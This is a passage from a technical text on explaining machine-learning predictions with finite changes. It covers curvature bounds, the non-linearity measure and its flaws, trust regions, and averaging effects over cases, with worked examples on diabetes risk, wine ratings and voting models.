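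For a logistic or tree model, some participants then had to judge whether a partial change would be enough, such as lowering the body-mass index to 29 and leaving glucose alone. It would not, because the stated change was the smallest sufficient one. Participants correctly answered only 53% of questions about what the counterfactual explanation conveyed, compared with 33% expected from guessing among three options. In only 39% of answers did they recognise that the explanation does not show whether glucose and body-mass index are the most influential features. Of the four types of explanation, participants most often over-interpreted those that were easiest to understand.

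This shows that readers go beyond what an explanation supports, but not that they do so by assuming a linear change. The outcome was either high or low risk, so no one had to estimate how much of a change a partial step would produce. The 53% also combines true and false statements, and both kinds included some about a partial change.

Function-learning experiments come closer to the mechanism. Participants see a value of one quantity, guess the value of another and receive feedback, usually over many trials. *Function estimation* reviews findings that people learn linear relationships more easily than non-linear ones. According to *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning* (2023), people often extend a relationship in a straight line even after learning that it is curved over the range they have seen. *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* cites a study in which participants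 used linear approximations to estimate values between the examples but had trouble extrapolating.

An experiment by Lewandowsky and co-authors shows how strong this preference can be. Each participant learned a function relating two quantities from 50 training trials. The participants formed chains, in which one person's answers became the next person's training examples. *Telephone Game With Functions*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that the chains ended in basically straight lines, seven eighths of them rising and one eighth falling. The result did not depend on the function the first person had learned.

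People do not always assume a straight line, however. *Function estimation* describes an experiment in which participants learned a quadratic function. Outside the training range, some continued along the parabola, while others gave answers close to that of the nearest example they had seen.

None of these experiments directly tests whether readers interpolate linearly from a reported finite change. Participants in function-learning experiments see dozens of examples, while the reader of an explanation sees one change and perhaps a sentence about the model. A preference for straight lines would plausibly have more influence when there is so little information, but this is a conjecture. To test it directly, researchers could show readers a single finite change, ask what half the step would do, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

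### A bound from the curvature

A linear reading is safe if the curve cannot stray far from the secant. How far it can stray depends on the curvature.

Let the gap be the model's prediction minus the height of the secant. The gap is zero at both ends of the step. To find its size at some distance s from the start, we can compare it with a parabola that is also zero at both ends:

1. At any distance u along the step, the parabola has the height K × u × (u − h). We choose K so that the parabola equals the gap at u = s.
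2. The gap minus the parabola is now zero at three places: the start, s and the end.
3. A smooth curve that is zero at two places has a slope of zero somewhere between them. The difference therefore has a slope of zero at two places, and so a second derivative of zero at some point ξ between those two.
4. The secant is straight, so the second derivative of the gap is f″. The parabola's second derivative is 2K. At ξ they are equal, which gives K = f″(ξ) / 2.

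The gap at distance s is therefore

f″(ξ) × s × (s − h) / 2.

If f″ is at most M in size along the step, the gap is largest when s × (h − s) is largest. That happens at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, so

|gap| ≤ M × h² / 8.

Rutgers University's *Math 573 Lecture Notes* give this bound for linear interpolation, which estimates a function between two known points with a straight line. The bound is a quarter of the one on the tangent's error over the same step.

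For the patient, M is about 0.096 and h is 2, so the curve stays within 4.8 points of the secant. The largest actual gap is 4.3 points. The bound implies that one unit adds between 12.7 and 22.4 points; it actually adds 13.2. For x² between −1 and 1, M is 2 and the bound is 1, which equals the gap at x = 0.

Scaling a finite change down is much safer than scaling it up or reversing it. The formula for the gap also works outside the step, provided that M limits the curvature there. At twice the step, and at the same step in the opposite direction, s × (s − h) is 2h², so the bound is M × h², eight times the bound inside the step. For the patient, this bound is 38.5 points, while the actual errors are 5.7 points for four units up and 26.6 points for two units down.

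Two steps of equal length can have very different gaps. The University of Bath's *Chapter 2 Interpolation* illustrates this with the square root of x, where the largest gap is about 0.04 from x = 1/4 to x = 1 but about 0.22 from x = 0 to x = 3/4. The second derivative grows without limit as x approaches zero, so there is no finite M for the second step and the bound does not limit the gap there.

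### A bound from the variation in slope

The curvature bound also fails for a ReLU network whose slope changes abruptly within the step. A second bound covers this case. It uses the variance of the slope instead of the curvature, and it limits the typical gap rather than the largest one.

The slope of the gap at any point is f′ minus the secant slope. Since the secant slope is the average of f′ over the step, the mean square of the gap's slope is the variance of f′. We still need to relate the size of the gap to the size of its slope.

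Any such gap, being zero at both ends, is a sum of sine waves that fit the step: one with a single arch, one with two arches, and so on. Taking the slope of the wave with k arches multiplies its mean square by (kπ/h)², which is at least (π/h)². The mean square of the gap's slope is therefore at least (π/h)² times the mean square of the gap. This result is known as Wirtinger's inequality, and it gives

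mean squared gap ≤ (h/π)² × variance of the slope along the step.

The patient's slope rises from 9 to 24.8 points per unit, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The root-mean-square gap is therefore at most (2/π) × 4.9, or 3.14 points, and its actual value is 3.13. The two values are close because the patient's gap is nearly a single arch of a sine wave, the only shape for which the root-mean-square gap equals the bound.

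For 1 − max(0, 1 − x) between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its variance is 0.25. The root-mean-square gap between the function and the straight line joining its endpoints is 0.29, and the bound is 0.32. The bound does not cover trees, because a tree's slope is zero wherever it exists and the variance does not reflect the jumps.

### What the two endpoints cannot supply

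Neither bound can be calculated from the finite change. Adding a ripple A × sin(πs/h) to the model's predictions along the step leaves the finite change the same, because the ripple is zero at both endpoints, yet its height A can be anything that the output scale allows. Ruling out such a ripple requires either knowledge of the model or more predictions.

The table shows how much we can infer about the patient's first unit from different kinds of knowledge, given that two units raise the risk from 10% to 45.1%.

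| Additional knowledge | Possible change after one unit (points) |
|---|---|
| The prediction is a probability | −10 to 90 |
| The prediction never falls as the feature rises | 0 to 35.1 |
| The slope is between 0 and 25 points per unit | 10.1 to 25.0 |
| The second derivative is at most 0.096 in size | 12.7 to 22.4 |
| The prediction at one unit | 13.2 |

The third row uses the "divide by 4" limit for a logistic model with a coefficient of 1. At most 25 of the 35.1 points can come from the second unit, so at least 10.1 must come from the first. An analyst will rarely have a useful limit on the slope or curvature of a random forest or a large network, so only the first and last rows are likely to apply to those models.

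Course notes from the University of Notre Dame's *CE 30125* acknowledge that the second derivative is typically unknown and suggest estimating it from known values of the function. With a prediction at the midpoint, the estimate is

[f(x + h) − 2f(x + h/2) + f(x)] / (h/2)².

For the patient this is 0.087, and substituting it for M in the curvature bound gives 4.3 points. That equals the midpoint gap the analyst has just measured, as it would for any function, so the estimate adds no guarantee about the rest of the step. For example, the estimate would not detect a ripple with two arches, which is zero at the midpoint as well as at the endpoints.

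More predictions help most when the analyst also has reason to think the model is smooth. Cutting the step into equal pieces and drawing a secant for each divides the curvature bound by the square of the number of pieces, as the University of Bath notes show. Reporting the patient's change as 13.2 points for the first unit and 21.9 for the second takes one extra prediction and lowers the bound on the gap from 4.8 points to 1.2. A reader who interpolates linearly within each unit will then be wrong by at most 1.1 points.

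## Measuring how far a finite change is from linear

The patient's curve deviates from the secant by at most 4.3 percentage points. Someone who knows the scale can judge whether that is a lot, but can't easily compare it with a gap of 200 bicycle rentals in another model. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore propose reporting a unitless score, the non-linearity measure (NLM), with each finite change. In their example, ten more years of age add 5 percentage points to a predicted diabetes risk, and the NLM is meant to show how confident a reader can be that five more years would add 2.5 points.

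### Definition

The calculation has six parts.

1. **The path.** Let t run from 0 to 1 and move the features from x to x + t·h. If several features change, they all complete the same fraction of their steps at the same time.
2. **The secant.** At each t, its height is f(x) + t × [f(x + h) − f(x)].
3. **The squared gap to the secant.** Subtract the secant's height from the prediction, square the result and average it over the path. Call this A.
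4. **The mean prediction.** Average f(x + t·h) over the path.
5. **The squared gap to the mean.** Subtract the mean from the prediction, square and average again. Call this B. It is the variance of the prediction along the step.
6. **The score.** NLM = 1 − A / B.

This is the R² of regression, with the secant in place of the fitted line and a continuous path in place of the data points. Scholbeck and colleagues considered using geometric distances between curves or a plain integral of the gap, but rejected both because they depend on the scale of the prediction.

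An NLM of 1 means that the prediction follows the secant exactly. At 0, the secant describes the path no better than a horizontal line at the mean prediction, and below 0 it does worse. The NLM can be negative because the secant must pass through both endpoints, even when a horizontal line would fit better. The R² of a least-squares line cannot fall below 0 on the data used to fit it, because the horizontal line is among the possible fits. Scholbeck and colleagues treat 0 as a hard limit below which an effect is non-linear, and leave any stricter limit between 0 and 1 to the analyst.

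### Three steps on the same parabola

For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, the prediction a fraction t of the way along is t² and the secant's height is t. The gap is t² − t, and the average of its square is 1/30. The mean prediction is 1/3, and the variance around it is 4/45. The NLM is 1 − (1/30) / (4/45) = 0.625.

| Step on x² | Finite change | Largest gap to the secant | A | B | NLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
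| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.033 | 0.089 | 0.625 |
| 5 to 6 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.033 | 10.089 | 0.997 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.533 | 0.089 | −5 |

The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so all three rows have the same curvature. The first two steps also have the same gap at every point, but their scores differ because the prediction moves by 11 in one and by 1 in the other. The NLM therefore measures curvature relative to how much the prediction moves within the step.

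For any step on this parabola, with length h and midpoint m, the formula simplifies to

NLM = 1 − 6h² / (60m² + h²).

A step that starts at x = 0 has its midpoint at h/2, and its score is 0.625 for every h, even though the curve gets closer to a flat line as the step shrinks. Where the slope is not zero, the score approaches 1 as the step shrinks.

### The patient's score

For the patient's two-unit increase in the running example, the root-mean-square gap between the prediction and the secant is 3.13 points, and the standard deviation of the prediction along the step is 10.28 points. The NLM is therefore 1 − (3.13 / 10.28)², or about 0.91, which is a good score.

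That is above 0.9, the threshold Scholbeck and colleagues use for an approximately linear effect. They call this threshold very high and say it leaves a margin of safety, though they also call the choice debatable. Yet halving the 35.1 points overstates the effect of the first unit by a third.

There are two reasons why the score is so lenient. The secant gets credit for the overall rise, which any steadily rising curve shares with it, and squaring makes moderate gaps look small. Suppose that the path is a piece of a parabola and that its midpoint lies off the secant by a share r of the finite change. Then

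NLM = 1 − 96r² / (15 + 16r²).

A gap of a tenth of the finite change lowers the score by only 0.06. The next table inverts this formula to give the error in the half-step reading at a given score.

| NLM | Midpoint gap, as a share of the finite change | Half-step reading if the curve gets steeper | Half-step reading if the curve flattens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 140% too high | 37% too low |
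| 0.9 | 13% | 34% too high | 20% too low |
| 0.95 | 9% | 22% too high | 15% too low |
| 0.99 | 4% | 9% too high | 7% too low |
| 0.999 | 1% | 3% too high | 2% too low |

In the diabetes example, with an NLM of 0.9, the value after five years could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 3.1 points, even for a curve this simple. For the half-step reading to be accurate to within 10%, the NLM needs to be nearly 0.99.

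The score can also rank two steps in the opposite order from the errors a patient would notice. A step of two units down, which takes the prediction from 10% to 1.5%, has an NLM of 0.69 and fails the threshold. Its largest gap along the way is 1.8 percentage points, less than half the 4.3 points on the upward step that passed. The downward step scores worse because its gap is larger relative to the finite change.

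### Simpson's rule and the number of predictions

A and B are integrals, and for most models software has to approximate them from a limited number of predictions. Löwe and colleagues use Simpson's 3/8 rule. To average a quantity q over the path, it combines four values:

average ≈ [q(0) + 3q(1/3) + 3q(2/3) + q(1)] / 8.

The software applies the rule three times, once each for the mean prediction, A and B. It can also cut the path into equal intervals and apply the rule to each. According to the fmeffects documentation, the default is one interval, and more intervals take longer but approximate the NLM better.

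With one interval, the step from 0 to 1 on x² scores 0.6 instead of 0.625, and the patient's step scores 0.897 instead of 0.907. The patient's step therefore fails the threshold at the default setting but passes with two intervals. The model is the same in both cases, so an analyst who applies a threshold should increase the number of intervals until the score stabilizes.

### Searching for the longest linear step

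So far we have chosen a step and then computed its NLM. In an early version of their paper, Scholbeck and colleagues suggest instead searching for the largest changes in, say, age and weight for which the NLM is at least 0.9. In the published version, they call the set of steps that meet the threshold a "local linear trust region".

They demonstrate the search on 4,898 Portuguese white wines, using a support vector machine (a model that can fit smooth curves) to predict tasters' ratings. For one wine with 10.7% alcohol, they try several changes in alcohol content and mark those that score below 0.9. They repeat the search for joint changes in alcohol and acidity (pH), and again find combinations that pass. When they also change potassium sulphate and apply the joint steps across the whole dataset, most wines show considerable non-linearity.

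Scholbeck and colleagues also use the trust region to criticise LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model, usually a straight line, to the predictions around a case. The analyst must choose the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight of other points falls with distance. In their example, two kernel widths give a flat or rising line, although the prediction falls as the feature increases from that case. A finite change also requires the analyst to choose a step size, but a doctor can interpret a change of five kilograms and not a kernel width.

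On the parabola, the trust region around x = 1 extends from 0.33 to 3.03. Around x = 0 it is empty, because every step scores 0.625.

The patient's trust region is more worrying, because with a threshold of 0.9 the "longest linear step" is not linear. The score falls to about 0.907 for steps of around two units, then recovers to 0.98 at 4.4 units, where the risk reaches 90%, and does not drop below 0.9 until about 5.7 units. The search would therefore accept a step that takes the risk from 10% to 97%, along nearly the whole S-shaped curve. About 3.6 units into that step, the prediction is near 80%, 15 points above the secant.

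Because of this recovery, the longest step that passes may be longer than some that fail. At the default of one interval, for example, a two-unit step fails and a 4.4-unit step passes. A search that works outwards and stops at the first failure therefore gives a different answer from one that tries every step.

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, consider all directions around a case instead of one path. They look for the largest hypercube centred on the case within which an explanation meets a stated quality standard, such as a minimum fidelity to the model, with high probability. Like the NLM, their method only needs to query the model, but it also provides a computable guarantee, which a score from four predictions lacks. Because the guarantee is probabilistic, the cube may still contain small regions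 where the explanation fails. An analyst with a definite step in mind needs less than this, because only the predictions along that step matter.

### Two simulations

Scholbeck and colleagues first simulate a case where the correct answer is known exactly. The function has one feature, x, which lies between −5 and 5. The function equals x when x is negative and 5 × sin(2x) otherwise, and the step is 2.

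From x = −3, a step of two units raises the function by 2 along a straight line, so the NLM is 1 and one unit adds exactly 1. From x = 1, the same step lowers the function from 4.5 to −1.4, a change of −5.9, and integrating along the step gives an NLM of about −0.6. This low score correctly indicates that the change is far from linear. Halving the change would predict a fall of 3.0 after one unit, but the function falls by 8.3 and then rises by 2.4.

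They then add random noise to the data and train a support vector machine on it. The trained model fits some of the noise, so it curves in places where the true function is straight, and the NLM drops there. The drop is correct because the NLM describes the model, but a low NLM is not evidence that the underlying process is non-linear.

Another variant adds a second feature to the function or multiplies the function by it, while the step still changes only the first feature. By Scholbeck and colleagues' own definition, the second feature should not affect the NLM in either case, although they write that it does. An added constant cancels out of both gaps, and a non-zero multiplier scales A and B equally. The finite change does depend on the multiplier, so an analyst has to look for such interactions in the finite changes, not in the NLM scores.

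The second simulation uses Friedman's regression problem, a standard test with ten features between 0 and 1, of which five matter:

y = 10 sin(π x₁ x₂) + 20 (x₃ − 0.5)² + 10 x₄ + 5 x₅.

Scholbeck and colleagues train a support vector machine on 1,000 noise-free cases and move each feature by 0.1. In the formula, this step in x₄ adds 1 to y and the same step in x₅ adds 0.5. The model's average changes are 0.92 and 0.46, and the NLM indicates strong linearity for both. Both effects are 8% too small, but the NLM can't detect this error because it measures only shape. For x₆, which has no influence on y, the average change is about zero.

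For x₃, the NLM is high at small and large values and low around 0.5, where the parabola turns. It also shows where the sine term peaks and joint increases in x₁ and x₂ begin to lower the prediction.

These detections agree with the true formula, on which a step of 0.1 in x₃ fails the 0.9 threshold if it starts between about 0.35 and 0.55. But they are misleading if read as a sign of stronger curvature. The second derivative with respect to x₃ is 40 everywhere, and the largest gap to the secant is 0.05 for every starting point, on an outcome that ranges from 0 to almost 30. The NLM found where the prediction levels off.

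### Where the score breaks down

If the prediction is constant along the step, A and B are both zero and the NLM is undefined. According to the source code in fmeffects' *R6 Class representing a forward marginal effect (FME)*, the package leaves every case whose finite change is exactly zero out of the average NLM. This rule excludes the undefined cases, but it also excludes the step from −1 to 1 on x², which has the worst score in the parabola table. The average finite change still includes all these cases, so the two averages in one printout can cover different sets of cases.

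**Changes near zero.** Suppose a step raises a risk by 0.01 percentage points along a piece of a parabola. If the midpoint is 0.001 percentage points off the secant, the NLM is 0.94. If it is 0.01 points off, the NLM is −2.1. Both gaps are too small to matter to a patient, but the first score indicates an almost straight line and the second indicates severe non-linearity.

A tree model can count as linear by this measure although its slope is zero almost everywhere. A single jump halfway along the step scores 0.67, which is higher than the score for the smooth step from 0 to 1 on x². Three equal jumps, at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the step, score 0.91 and pass the threshold. With these three jumps, a small change in the feature leaves the prediction unchanged unless it crosses a jump, which adds a third of the total change.

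The numerical approximation makes this worse because it uses the prediction only at its evaluation points. With one interval, the three-jump staircase gets a perfect score of 1, since the prediction lies on the secant at one third and two thirds of the step. A single jump at 70% of the step and one at 99% both get −0.90 with one interval, although their exact scores are 0.41 and −32.

Using too few intervals can miss smooth ripples in the same way. On the step from 0 to 1, the function x + 0.5 × sin(6πx) meets its secant at every multiple of 1/6, so one interval and two intervals both give an NLM of 1. The exact value is 0.2.

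When several features change, the NLM applies only if they change in proportion, an assumption that Scholbeck and colleagues call somewhat restrictive. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)² and raise both features together from 0 to 1. The features stay equal, so the prediction equals x₁ and the NLM is 1. But raising x₁ alone from 0 to 1 adds 11 to the prediction instead of 1. For a patient who will gain five kilograms over ten years, a high NLM supports the reading that half the weight gain and half the years give half the effect, but it does not cover a patient who gains all the weight in the first year.

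**Averages.** The score has no lower limit, so a few very negative scores can dominate the mean. In the bicycle forest, Löwe and colleagues report an average NLM of 0.36 for a 5-degree rise in temperature combined with a 10-point drop in humidity, and conclude that the secant is a bad description on average. Nine days at 0.95 and one at −4.95 would give the same average, though their plot shows both nearly linear and clearly non-linear days. For some summaries, negative scores are set to zero first, which raises the average. The share of cases above a stated threshold is easier to interpret than either mean. All of these scores were computed with the default of one interval, which uses four predictions per day, on a model whose predictions change in jumps.

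Despite these faults, the NLM distinguishes the patient's model from the more extreme curves of the previous section, all of which have the same finite change of 35.1 points.

| Model | NLM | Extra risk avoided by halting the rise at one unit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 17.5 |
| Patient's model | 0.91 | 21.9 |
| Rise, then a fall | −1.4 | −24.9 |
| Threshold at 1.8 units | −1.7 | 35.1 |
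| Early rise, then a plateau | −1.8 | 0 |

The last score assumes a straight rise over the first half unit. We can correctly conclude from the negative scores that we shouldn't interpolate, but not what to do instead, because the threshold and the plateau have almost the same score but call for opposite decisions about the treatment.

### Other checks

The alternative that requires the least computation is a single prediction at the midpoint. For the patient, this is 23.2%, 4.3 points below the secant, and it also gives the exact effect of half the step. A midpoint check misses the nonlinearity of any curve that crosses the secant there, as happens for the second patient from the previous section, whose feature rises by six units. The NLM misses it too, at 0.96 for that step, although the curve is 9.1 points off the secant a quarter of the way along.

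Comparing the slopes at both ends with the secant slope reveals the nonlinearity in this case. On a straight line, all three are equal. For the second patient, both end slopes are 4.5 points per unit, while the secant slope is 15.1. Comparing the end slopes only with each other would miss the nonlinearity, because they are equal here.

If the analyst also knows that the slope only rises or only falls along the step, the end slopes limit the gap. The curve then lies between the secant and the two tangents, and the gap is largest where the tangents cross. With slopes a and b at the ends and a secant slope of s, it can be at most

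h × (s − a) × (b − s) / (b − a).

For the first patient, whose end slopes are 9.0 and 24.8 and whose secant slope is 17.5, the limit is 7.8 points. This is looser than the curvature bound of 4.8 points from the previous section, but calculating it doesn't require the largest second derivative. End slopes are not useful for tree models.

A third option is to predict at many evenly spaced points and report the largest gap in the units of the outcome. With the step cut into 20 pieces, this takes 19 further predictions and gives 4.3 points for the patient. A doctor can compare that figure directly with the size of a risk that would change the treatment, and the figure stays small when both the change and the gap are negligible. This method can still miss a spike narrower than one piece.

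The analyst can plot these predictions over a feature's whole range as *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves, which *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) describes. For each case, the analyst sets the feature of interest to every value observed in the data, holds the other features fixed, and draws the predictions as a curve. In one of the paper's plots, the predictions for some cases rise with age, unlike the average pattern.

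A finite change is the vertical distance between two points on a case's ICE curve, so the curve contains the finite change for every step. It also shows where a threshold or plateau lies, which the NLM does not. A related plot shows the slope of each smoothed curve, so a linear effect appears as a horizontal line.

ICE curves also have drawbacks. A full set for the 731 days of bicycle data could take 731 × 731, or about 534,000, predictions. Löwe and colleagues add that the curves are likely to include extrapolations because they cover the feature's whole range, and that the exact effect for one case is hard to read from a crowded plot. The last two problems largely disappear if the analyst draws only one case's curve, and only between the two endpoints.

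The path has only one dimension however many features change, so we can always plot the prediction against t, the fraction of the step completed. This plot shows everything that the NLM summarises. Scholbeck and colleagues see an advantage for the NLM when more than two features change, because nobody can draw the prediction surface, but the plot against t doesn't require that surface.

| Check | Further model queries | Result for the patient | What it can miss |
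|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint prediction | 1 | 4.3 points below the secant | Curves that cross the secant at the midpoint |
| Slopes at both ends | 2 slopes | 9.0 and 24.8, against 17.5 | Kinks, jumps and ripples inside the step |
| NLM, one interval | 2 | 0.897 | Anything between the thirds of the step |
| Largest gap over 20 pieces | 19 | 4.3 points | Spikes narrower than a piece |
| Plot of the curve | One per plotted point | The visible shape | Spikes between plotted points |

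The default NLM already requires predictions at one third and two thirds of the step. For the patient, these are 17.8% and 29.7%. Printing them next to the score takes no extra computation and gives the reader two exact intermediate effects. For a single case, the midpoint prediction or a small plot is usually better than the NLM. The NLM is most useful for sorting thousands of cases to find the curves that deserve a closer look.

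### Wording the result

What an analyst can write about the steps within a step depends on which check supports it.

| Evidence | Justified wording |
|---|---|
| The two endpoints only | "Two more units raise the predicted risk by 35.1 points. Smaller steps were not examined." |
| A midpoint prediction | "The first unit adds 13.2 points and the second adds 21.9." |
| An NLM of 0.91 | "The straight line between the endpoints accounts for most of the variation in the prediction along the step." |
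| An NLM of 0 or less | "The change is not a steady one, and its size for smaller steps has to be calculated separately." |
| A largest gap of 4.3 points over 20 pieces | "At the points checked, the prediction is within 4.3 points of a straight line." |
| A known limit on the curvature | "The prediction is never more than 4.8 points from a straight line." |
| No NLM because the finite change is zero | "The predictions at the two endpoints are equal." |

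None of these results justifies saying "each unit adds 17.5 points" for this patient unless the gap to the secant is too small to affect the reader's decision.

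## Averaging over many cases

A hospital that uses the patient's model for thousands of people may want one figure for all of them. It can calculate that figure in several ways:

- The **average slope** is the mean of the slopes at all cases.
- The **average finite change** is the mean of f(x + h) − f(x) over all cases, each starting from its own feature values.
- The **effect at the average** is the slope or finite change for one artificial case whose features all have their mean values.

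Both averages go by the name "average marginal effect". The usual name for the effect at the average is "marginal effect at the mean".

Suppose the hospital has only two patients, ours at 10% risk and another at 90%. Their log-odds are −2.197 and 2.197, so a patient with average feature values has log-odds of 0 and a risk of 50%.

| Quantity | Patient at 10% | Patient at 90% | Average of the two | Effect at the average |
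|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (points per unit) | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| One unit up (points) | 13.2 | 6.1 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Two units up (points) | 35.1 | 8.5 | 21.8 | 38.1 |

The slope at the average is nearly three times the average slope, because the curve is steepest at 50% and neither patient is at that point. For a two-unit step, the average slope predicts a change of 18 points, while the average finite change is 21.8. This error is smaller than the one for either patient because the tangent estimate is too low for one and too high for the other.

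The average effect over many cases can equal the effect at the average case even when the model is curved. For f(x) = x², the slope 2x is linear in x, so the mean slope equals the slope at the mean for any data. The average slope still differs from the average finite change. If the cases have a mean of zero, the average slope is 0, but increasing x by one unit raises f by 1 on average.

### The trouble with the average case

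Gelman and Pardoe use two hypothetical data sets to show that the effect at the average can be too large or too small. Their logistic model has a binary input u and a continuous input v, and they measure the effect of switching u from 0 to 1.

In one data set, the values of v lie near both ends of the curve. Switching u typically raises the expected outcome from 0.02 to 0.05 or from 0.96 to 0.99, so the average change is 0.03. At the mean of v, the same switch raises it from 0.36 to 0.60, a change of 0.24 that does not describe any case in the data. In the other data set, the mean of v falls on a flat part of the curve, where the switch adds only 0.03, but many cases lie on the steep part, so the average change is 0.11.

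For a logistic model whose cases lie close together, the slope at the average case overestimates the average slope if that case's probability is between about 21% and 79%, and underestimates it outside this range.

In *Behind the Curve*, Hanmer and Kalkan (2013) found that among 2006 articles in three leading political science journals that used models such as logistic regression, 68% calculated effects for the average case and 1% averaged over the observed cases. Almost a fifth of the articles that used the average case set all other features to their means even when this made no sense. In one American election survey, for example, the mean age is 47, but the mean of age squared is 2,528, the square of about 50.

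Hanmer and Kalkan also fitted a model of the choice between George W. Bush and John Kerry in 2004. The average case was a white 48-year-old woman with moderate views, no party and an associate degree, among other characteristics, and nobody in the survey matched the full description. Her predicted probability of voting for Bush was 60%, while the average prediction over the actual respondents was 51%, the same as Bush's share of the popular vote. Changing her view of the economy from "the same" to "somewhat worse" moved her prediction by 17 percentage points, but making the same change for every respondent moved the average prediction by only 4.

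Hanmer and Kalkan conclude that researchers should average over observed cases, because their theories concern populations rather than a hypothetical voter. This seems right for claims about a population, but a doctor treating one patient still needs the finite difference for that patient.

An average over observed cases can also combine different step sizes. Gelman and Pardoe consider all the plausible increases in an input given the other inputs, then divide the average change in output by the average step. Averaging the secant slopes would be less stable. Suppose the output changes by 1 over a step of 10 in one case, and by 0.05 over a step of 0.01 in another. The secant slopes are 0.1 and 5. Their mean is 2.55, almost all of it from the smaller step. Dividing the total change by the total step gives about 0.105.

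### Effects that cancel

An average effect over real cases can differ from the effect in every one of them. In the support vector machine that predicts tasters' ratings of Portuguese white wines on a scale from 1 to 10, raising the pH by 0.3 changes the predicted rating by about zero on average. But it raises the rating by 0.12 for wines with at most 11.4% alcohol and lowers it by 0.39 for stronger wines. For these effects to cancel, roughly three quarters of the wines must be in the weaker group.

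A reader who saw only the overall average would conclude that pH hardly matters to the model. Löwe and colleagues call this aggregation bias, a false conclusion about individuals drawn from a figure for the whole population. Reporting the standard deviation of the finite changes next to their average would warn readers. In the wine model, the difference between the two groups alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2.

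A regression tree can find such groups automatically:

1. Calculate the finite change for every case.
2. Train a new tree to predict these changes from the cases' features.
3. At each split, the tree picks a feature and a cut point that make the changes within each group more alike.
4. Average the finite changes within each final group.

Suppose four wines with 9%, 10%, 12% and 13% alcohol have finite changes of +0.1, +0.2, −0.4 and −0.3. The squared distances from their overall mean add up to 0.26. Splitting between 10% and 12% reduces the sum of squared distances from the group means to 0.01, while splitting between 9% and 10% reduces it only to 0.21. A tree that minimises squared distances will therefore split between 10% and 12%. The wine analysis instead used a conditional inference tree, which uses statistical tests to select splits. Analysts can then also average the NLM within each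 group.

The tree made the same wine split in all 500 repetitions, each using a random 63.2% of the data. But this tree was allowed only one split, and the contrast between the groups was strong. Trees are generally unstable because they choose their splits one after another, so a small change in the data can alter an early split and every split below it. Löwe and colleagues list this as a limitation of subgroup averages and suggest statistical tests for the splits or a different algorithm. When checking stability, it is better to compare the groups than the trees, since two trees can split in a different order and still produce the same groups.

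An analyst can calculate a confidence interval for a group's average from the standard deviation of its finite changes and the number of cases. But the usual interval doesn't account for how the tree forms groups, which is by splitting cases whose effects look different. The analyst can avoid this problem by finding the groups in one half of the data and calculating the averages in the other.

### Elementary effects

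Engineers and scientists face a similar problem with simulations that have many inputs and take a long time to run. In 1991, Max Morris proposed a screening method based on elementary effects. An elementary effect is the secant slope for one input at one location, with the other inputs held fixed.

The method starts at a random point on a grid and changes one input at a time until each has changed once. With ten inputs, this takes 11 runs of the simulation. The analyst repeats the procedure from other starting points and collects a set of elementary effects for each input.

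According to *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025), the mean estimates the input's overall effect, and the standard deviation reflects non-linearity and interactions. If positive and negative effects cancel, the mean of their absolute values is a better measure of influence. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 4(x₂ − 0.5)², steps of 0.5 in x₂ starting at 0 and at 0.5 change f by −2 and 2 per unit of x₂. The mean of these effects is 0, but the mean of their absolute values is 2.

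| Input | Elementary effects | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | −2, 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

From the mean alone, x₂ would seem to have no effect. The standard deviation shows that it has one, but not whether the effect varies because the function is curved in x₂ or because x₂ interacts with another input. For example, in the function x₁ × x₂, the elementary effect of x₁ always equals x₂, so it varies between locations even though the function is a straight line in x₁.

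The derivative-based counterpart replaces secant slopes with slopes and averages their squares. This mean square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, so it combines both of Morris's measures. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes its purpose as bounding the Sobol' total index, which is the share of the output's variance that involves a given input, alone or through interactions. If the inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a version of Wirtinger's inequality gives

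total index ≤ mean squared slope / (π² × variance of the output).

In the example, the bound for x₁ is 0.59 and the true index is 0.48. For x₂ the bound is 3.1, which is useless because a share cannot exceed 1. The bound is most helpful near zero, where it proves that the input is unimportant. It does not hold for decision trees, because their slopes would make it zero for every input.

Elementary effects are still used. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applied them to Pulse, a simulator of human physiology. It then trained a tree-based model on the simulator's output and calculated SHAP values for that model. The two methods largely agreed on the three most important inputs. The study treats the elementary effects as its main result because they measure how the simulator itself responds to deliberate changes, while the SHAP values describe the tree-based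 model.

### Partial dependence

Groups and standard deviations show that effects vary, but not how they change along a feature's range. A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction at each value of the feature. To find its height at a value z, the analyst sets the feature to z in every case, leaves the other features unchanged and averages the predictions:

PD(z) = [f(z, other features of case 1) + … + f(z, other features of case n)] / n.

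The partial dependence (PD) curve is the average of the cases' ICE curves, so PD(z + h) − PD(z) is the average change in the model's output when every case moves from z to z + h. Hanmer and Kalkan's 4-point difference is of this kind, because they set every respondent's view of the economy to "the same" before changing it. In an average finite change, each case starts at its own value instead.

According to Löwe and colleagues, the average change in prediction over the cases equals the change in the partial dependence curve for the same step if the prediction function is linear in the feature. This holds even if interactions with other features make the slope differ from case to case. If the function is curved in the feature, the two generally differ. For f(x) = x² and cases at x = 0 and x = 4, a one-unit step adds 1 and 9, an average of 5. The partial dependence curve is x² itself, which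 rises by 1 from x = 0 and by 9 from x = 4.

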